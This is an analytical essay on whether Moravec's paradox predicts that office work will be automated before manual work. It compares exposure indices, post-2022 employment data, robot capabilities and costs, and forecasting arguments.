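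Frey and Osborne's probabilities also had a negative coefficient, but a small one. With the other measures held constant, an occupation they had rated certain to be automatable would have a β only about 0.04 lower than one they had rated certain to be safe. An occupation with the highest of Webb's robot scores would have a β about 0.37 lower than one with the lowest. Frey and Osborne's small coefficient does not mean that the two rankings nearly agree, because the regression already accounts for robot exposure and routine manual work, which capture much of the difference between a roofer and a writer.

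In *Navigating Workforce Transformation*, Zhang and Schintler treated the two kinds of exposure as separate risks. They used Frey and Osborne's probabilities and a language-model measure by Edward Felten and colleagues to sort occupations into four groups. Marketing specialists, for example, are exposed to language models but score low on Frey and Osborne's measure, while customer support workers score high on both. Sorting occupations this way is more useful than asking which ranking is right. However, Zhang and Schintler describe Frey and Osborne's measure as mainly about rule-based, repetitive work, though Frey and Osborne had tried to go beyond that.

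### How much of the reversal comes from the question

Language models cannot lift or grip anything, and the rubric reflects this. It allows the imaginary worker a laptop and any software or computer hardware the task mentions, but no "other physical tools or materials". In one example, adjusting and repairing equipment is labelled E0 because most of the task "requires hands or other embodiment". Eloundou and colleagues themselves labelled the clearly physical activities and left most of the rest to the contractors. A mostly physical task was almost certain to be labelled E0.

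Physical jobs therefore rank at the bottom largely because of how exposure is defined. A study of exposure to forklifts would put warehouse workers first and lawyers last, but it would not show that law is harder to automate than lifting. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged this and attributed the negative link with robot exposure to the fact that language models do not do physical tasks. The top of the ranking is more informative, because the rubric did not require raters to decide that a model could halve the time for most of a translator's tasks.

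Later tests of model output can separate the two effects. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, drew on a study by Mertens and colleagues, who asked experienced workers whether they would accept language models' answers to O*NET tasks. The share of tasks on which a model could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent varied fivefold between job families. On those tasks, workers accepted between 50 and 69 percent of answers, depending on the job family. Overall, the models completed 12 percent of tasks acceptably in construction and 52 percent in computing and mathematics. Nearly all of that gap comes from whether a text-based system can help with a task at all, rather than how well it does when it can. Legal work had the lowest acceptance rate, although models could potentially help with 85 percent of its tasks.

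This weakens the exposure scores as evidence for Moravec's paradox but does not make them worthless. Researchers studied language models in 2023 because those models could already write and program, while no robot could do comparably varied work in a kitchen or on a building site. That difference between the technologies supports the paradox. The exposure scores show how the same difference applies to occupations, so treating them as independent confirmation would count the evidence twice.

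A job with low exposure to language models may still be automated by other technology. A stonemason's score of zero means only that neither a chatbot nor software built on one would halve the time needed for any of the job's tasks. The rubric considers a person working with a language model, so steering a truck would count as unexposed even if a driverless truck could make the whole trip.

### Schaal's index

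Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to measure how automatable tasks are in principle, so that the results would not go out of date with each new model. The index covers about 19,000 O*NET tasks and follows a 2024 essay on Moravec's paradox by the researcher Ege Erdil. Each task gets 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria, with 2 the most automatable:

- Performance variance is how much trained workers differ at the task. Schaal builds on Moravec's evolutionary explanation: people are uniformly good at old skills, so large differences suggest a newer one. Drawing blood gets 0 and devising trading strategies gets 2.
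- Data abundance is how many digital examples of the task exist. Adjusting a machine by feel and sound gets 0 and debugging software gets 2.
- Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people find hard to put into words. Tasks that need a lot of it get 0.
- The algorithmic efficiency gap is the advantage of the human brain over a neural network. Repairing a home's plumbing gets 0 and writing software documentation gets 2.

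Schaal had three AI models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, score the tasks, and averaged their answers. The four criteria have equal weight, so a task with scores of 2, 2, 0 and 1 gets (2 + 2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1.25. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with double weight for tasks that O*NET lists as core.

Online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers and market research analysts were among the most exposed occupations, while riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters were among the least exposed. Among broad categories, management, STEM and the sciences were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Exposure generally rose with wages. Pharmacy technicians were also in the top five, but Schaal thought this was probably an error, because Google's model rated almost every job with "technician" in its title as highly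 exposed.

Schaal's index correlated at 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and negatively with Frey and Osborne's. Schaal took the 0.72 as validation of AI scoring because the two sets of instructions were quite different. Both, however, assumed that AI is less suited to physical tasks. Schaal instructed the models to give 0 on the efficiency gap to tasks that require significant physical manipulation, and 0 on data abundance to tasks that people mainly demonstrate physically. The instructions' explanation of performance variance also repeats Moravec's evolutionary argument. An index built this way will put construction near the bottom whether or not Moravec was right, so its ranking cannot count as evidence for the paradox.

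Gao and Huang (2026) used language models to divide O*NET activities into 15,817 small actions and reported an average automation score of 0.054 for physical work with tools and 0.499 for planning and design. Agreement among indices of this kind is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models are trained on much the same text, including a great deal of writing about which jobs AI threatens. Similar scores may therefore reflect a common opinion in that text.

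The tacit knowledge criterion counteracts the rest of the index. Schaal's instructions equate tacit knowledge with training and seniority, so a task that a beginner can do gets a 2. Polanyi's paradox also covers tasks that require no seniority, such as breaking an egg. Schaal's definition makes simple manual work look more automatable and senior professional work less so. It also makes the finding that better-paid workers have more tacit knowledge unsurprising, since senior people usually earn more.

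Schaal's index is more useful as a forecast because it uses the paradox to rank occupations, and anyone can later check whether machines took over the work in that order.

### Adding robots

Sartor and colleagues built a robot exposure index to complement the ones for language models. They used 78 academic, industry and government documents to list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and planning a path. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities in O*NET, such as manual dexterity. An occupation's score is the average of these ratings, weighted toward the abilities the occupation depends on most.

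Of 774 occupations, pile-driver operators were the most exposed to robots, followed by sewing machine operators. Heavy truck drivers were also in the top ten. Telemarketers, who topped Frey and Osborne's ranking, were third from the bottom. Exposure fell as wages and required education rose. Five of the twenty most exposed occupations, including pile-driver, dredge and paving-machine operators, are on Eloundou and colleagues' list of jobs with no tasks exposed to language models.

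Across 22 job families, the ranking by robot exposure was almost the reverse of Felten's ranking for language models, with a correlation of −0.93. Construction was the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models. Part of this reversal is arithmetic, because both measures average over the same list of abilities, and an occupation with more weight on physical abilities has less left for mental ones. The robot index also has the same weakness as Frey and Osborne's dexterity variables, since it relies on O*NET's ratings of human skill.

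Sartor and colleagues describe their scores as an upper limit on what robots could affect if the technology fulfils its promise. The scores exclude cost, safety rules and what current robots can do. They therefore show that manual work is exposed to some kind of automation, but not whether it will be automated before or after office work. To forecast the order, researchers also need to know how well robots perform each task now. Sartor and colleagues point to a 2026 study by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff that begins to provide this information by scoring whether robots demonstrated so far can do each physical task in O*NET.

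## What has happened to office and manual jobs since 2022

If exposure to language models reduces employment, office jobs should have grown more slowly than manual jobs since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and among young Americans they have. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, and divided occupations into fifths by their β scores.

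Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing people, and base pay hardly changed. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

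### How far the payroll figures can be trusted

The comparison is roughly between office and manual work, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates. But anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. They point out that the adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because AI may be best at reproducing what people learn in formal education. It is impossible to tell from their data which figure is closer to the truth.

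Exposed occupations had also begun to lose ground before anyone could use ChatGPT at work, an objection raised in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). These occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The end of the boom can account for all but about 17 points of that decline.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of their work, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration.

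Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same damage in unemployment. They used a monthly government survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through the summer of 2026, because unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer. The graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. However, a graduate who works in a restaurant after failing to find a job as an analyst counts as employed, so hiring for jobs exposed to AI could fall without unemployment rising.

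Studies from other countries are also consistent with fewer openings and few dismissals. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that in France permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

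### Where people actually use AI

Unlike exposure scores, records of use show what people have language models do. In March 2026 Anthropic calculated how much of each occupation's work Claude was already doing, giving tasks that a person did with Claude half the weight of fully automated ones. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers scored 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers were in occupations that scored zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and dishwashers.

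These low scores, like the zeros in the exposure study, add little to the case for Moravec's paradox. The high scores are more informative because they show how far actual use lags behind the 2023 estimates. In computing and mathematics, Claude covered 33 percent of the work, compared with a theoretical 94 percent. Anthropic also found that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, though this was only just statistically significant.

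### Clerks are losing ground and managers are not

Exposure scores do worse at predicting which office jobs will shrink. In a 2026 Substack newsletter, Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, compared the growth of occupations in 2015–19 and 2023–25 using federal data from about 1.1 million workplaces. The figures below are in percent per year relative to the average job, adjusted for the industries that employ each occupation. If receptionists are concentrated in shrinking industries, for example, the adjustment removes the part of their decline due to those industries.

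| Occupation or group | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Art and design workers | +2.8 | −2.7 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Life scientists | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| Operations specialties managers | +4.7 | +5.5 |

Simple headcounts also show the clerical decline. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, the Daily Herald reported. Combined employment in the 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026).

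This is close to the order that the routine-task model predicts, with clerks losing ground to managers and professionals. The exposure rankings instead rate many professionals as at least as exposed as clerks. Levanon tested two of these rankings on 29 groups of white-collar occupations. Job growth had a correlation of +0.28 with Felten's scores and +0.05 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores. If the scores were good predictors of job losses, the correlations would be clearly negative.

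With only 29 groups, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. The test also leaves out manual work, so it can't show whether office workers as a whole have done worse than cooks or roofers. It does show that exposure is a poor guide to which office workers are losing their jobs, though Eloundou and colleagues never claimed that exposure would predict this.

Levanon explains the pattern by how much of a job remains once AI does the tasks it can. Little remains of a records clerk's job, but a manager still has to persuade people, coordinate them and answer for the result. Task lists leave out this accountability because it belongs to the position.

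Levanon denies that this is the old routine-task distinction. Translation is non-routine in the 2003 sense, yet employment of translators fell. Levanon considers a job vulnerable if an employer can specify and check its output with little human judgement. This test gives the same results as the 2003 one for clerks and managers, but different results for tasks that a machine can learn from examples even though nobody can spell out how to do them. Levanon's test is therefore best understood as the routine-task model revised for machine learning. Graphic designers are a difficult case for it because their employment also fell, even though clients judge designs largely by taste.

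It is uncertain how much of the clerical decline is due to language models. Levanon concedes that offshoring or a general slowdown in office hiring could produce some of the same figures, and that several declines began before the new models arrived. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure to AI but low on current use. If software is replacing clerks' work, some of that software probably predates language models.

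### Two centuries of patents

The shift toward automating office work also began long before ChatGPT. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes how Huben Liu, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller compared patents from 1850 to 2024 with descriptions of the jobs in the US census. Like Webb, they counted a task as exposed if its description closely matched that of a patented technology. A language model wrote the task descriptions, so the results for early decades depend partly on how accurately it described nineteenth-century work.

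Manual tasks were by far the most exposed from the mid-nineteenth century onward. Cognitive tasks began to grow steadily more exposed around the mid-twentieth century, as computers spread, though manual tasks remained the most exposed overall. Seegmiller calls the change "a 50-year trend in the making".

For a century, machines that could not see replaced manual labour in factories arranged to suit them. This history counts against reading Moravec's paradox to mean that physical work is safe from automation. The paradox applies to manual work that nobody has arranged for machines, such as repairing a sink in an old house.

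The four researchers also found that, from 1910 on, greater exposure generally reduced an occupation's employment growth, but exposure limited to a few of its tasks increased it, because workers could concentrate on the rest. This supports Levanon's explanation of why managers have done better than clerks. For the next five to ten years, their model predicts lower relative demand for clerical, technical and managerial jobs, with the largest drop for jobs that require average education. Employment data already match the forecast for clerical jobs, but not for managerial ones.

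### What robots can do and what they cost

Warehouse work has held up better than many people expected. After adjusting for industry, Levanon found that employment of stockers, hand labourers and forklift operators was roughly flat in 2023–25, because warehousing grew fast enough to offset any jobs lost to automation. Employment of hand packagers fell as automated packaging lines replaced them. Vending machine repairers lost work because cashless payment and remote monitoring left them with less to repair.

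Robots can do more than these figures suggest. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rated how well existing robots perform the physical tasks in US jobs, counting as a robot any autonomous machine that senses and acts. It found that robots can do about three-quarters of physical work, or 34 percent of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Robots can do some tasks only on an assembly line built for them, and others only in a fairly orderly place such as a warehouse. Few robots can work somewhere as unpredictable as a public road.

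Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to automation, while nursing and general repair are not, even in tightly controlled surroundings. Driverless cars and trucks now use public roads, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that the cars are already much safer than human drivers. Driving requires a lot of perception but hardly any handling of objects, since a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake. A repairer must also reach, grip and judge force by touch. So, of the skills in Moravec's paradox, engineers have made more progress on perception than on handling objects.

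Even where robots can do the work, they are rarely worth buying. Anthropic found them cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and estimated that the share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if robot prices kept falling at their past rate. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported in the South Korean news site iNews24 that this rate is about 3 percent a year. Compounded over 40 years, it would make robots about 70 percent cheaper.

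In welding, for example, a robot with a camera can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Choi reports that automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. If that cost fell by 3 percent a year and wages stayed the same, it would take more than fifty years to match the cost of employing a welder. Packing is one of the few exceptions, because robots can do 97 percent of the work at a competitive price. It is also the warehouse job in which Levanon found a decline.

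### Why movement is harder to learn than text

The usual explanation for the lag in robotics is a shortage of data. Language models learned from the enormous amount of writing that people had put on the internet. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that there is no comparable store of recorded movement. Writing a letter produces text that a model can learn from, but tightening a pipe joint leaves no record of how hard the plumber turned the wrench or when the thread began to slip.

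Engineers can collect such records by having people steer robots remotely, or train robots in simulation. Remote control is slow and expensive, and simulated objects don't slip, bend and stick quite as real ones do. A robot has less to learn in a controlled environment. If every box arrives the same way up, a few examples may be enough.

Under this explanation, companies can reduce the problem by gathering more data, whereas Moravec's explanation rests on how long ago grasping evolved, which nobody can change. Every robot at work adds to the data by recording its own movements. Getting started is difficult, however, because few customers will buy robots that have not yet learned to be useful.

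### Can the paradox tell us how long manual jobs will last?

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, used the paradox to estimate how hard various economic tasks would be to automate. Machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. If handling objects is harder still, manual jobs should last a long time.

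The recent record gives some support to this view. Anthropic estimates that each year robots become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that rate they would need about 34 years to master half of what remains. Past forecasts have also been too optimistic. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told *Time* that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 South Korea's information minister expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected many such predictions in a chart titled "Robotics is always about a decade away".

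But a steady trend is a poor guide if progress comes in jumps. Narayanan's example is computer vision, which people used to cite as proof of the paradox. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book. Anyone who had extrapolated from the previous twenty years would have failed to predict the improvement.

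Those who expect a similar jump in robotics can point to models that control robots directly from camera images and written instructions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that such models can work in unfamiliar places, carry out long tasks and transfer skills from one robot body to another. OpenAI's Astra, a general model not built for robots, has also beaten the best specialised models at manipulation. If knowledge learned from text and pictures carries over to movement, robots may need much less movement data than people assumed.

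The best reason for doubt comes from the same researchers. When they gave Claude models everyday situations in writing, the models nearly always behaved safely and honestly. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand what was around them. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a real home, but a robot that failed that often would be no use around small children, however quickly it was improving. The results show Moravec's paradox within a single system, which could reason about a room described in writing but could not reliably make sense of one through a camera.

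Narayanan thinks both sides should stop relying on the paradox. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers rarely discuss these because they find them uninteresting. They discuss tasks that are easy only for people, which make good research problems, and tasks that are easy only for machines, which make useful products. Anyone who looks only at those two groups will see a paradox, whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

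Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Abstract reasoning may have evolved recently, but it may depend on older abilities and on common sense, in which case machines cannot master it without them. In his view, AI reasons well in closed domains like chess, where it gets immediate feedback, and much less well in open ones like law. He calls superhuman reasoning a myth. AI's later successes in mathematics weaken that claim, but they fit his point about feedback, because a computer can check a proof.

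His argument about selection is strong against the paradox as a general law but weaker against forecasts about jobs, because AI researchers did not choose what employers pay people to do. O*NET lists the work of dishwashers and lawyers whether or not anyone finds it interesting. But a list of current jobs is also a biased sample. Machines have already taken over many of the manual tasks that were easy to automate, so the remaining manual work will tend to look hard to automate.

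Narayanan concludes that people can manage without such predictions, because new technology spreads slowly enough for them to react. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and policymakers are only now responding. Chatbots have spread much faster. According to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, nearly half of American workers had adopted generative AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release. An employer can give every clerk a language model through a web browser, but has to buy, install and maintain robots one by one. Office work would therefore probably change first even if manual work were no harder to automate.
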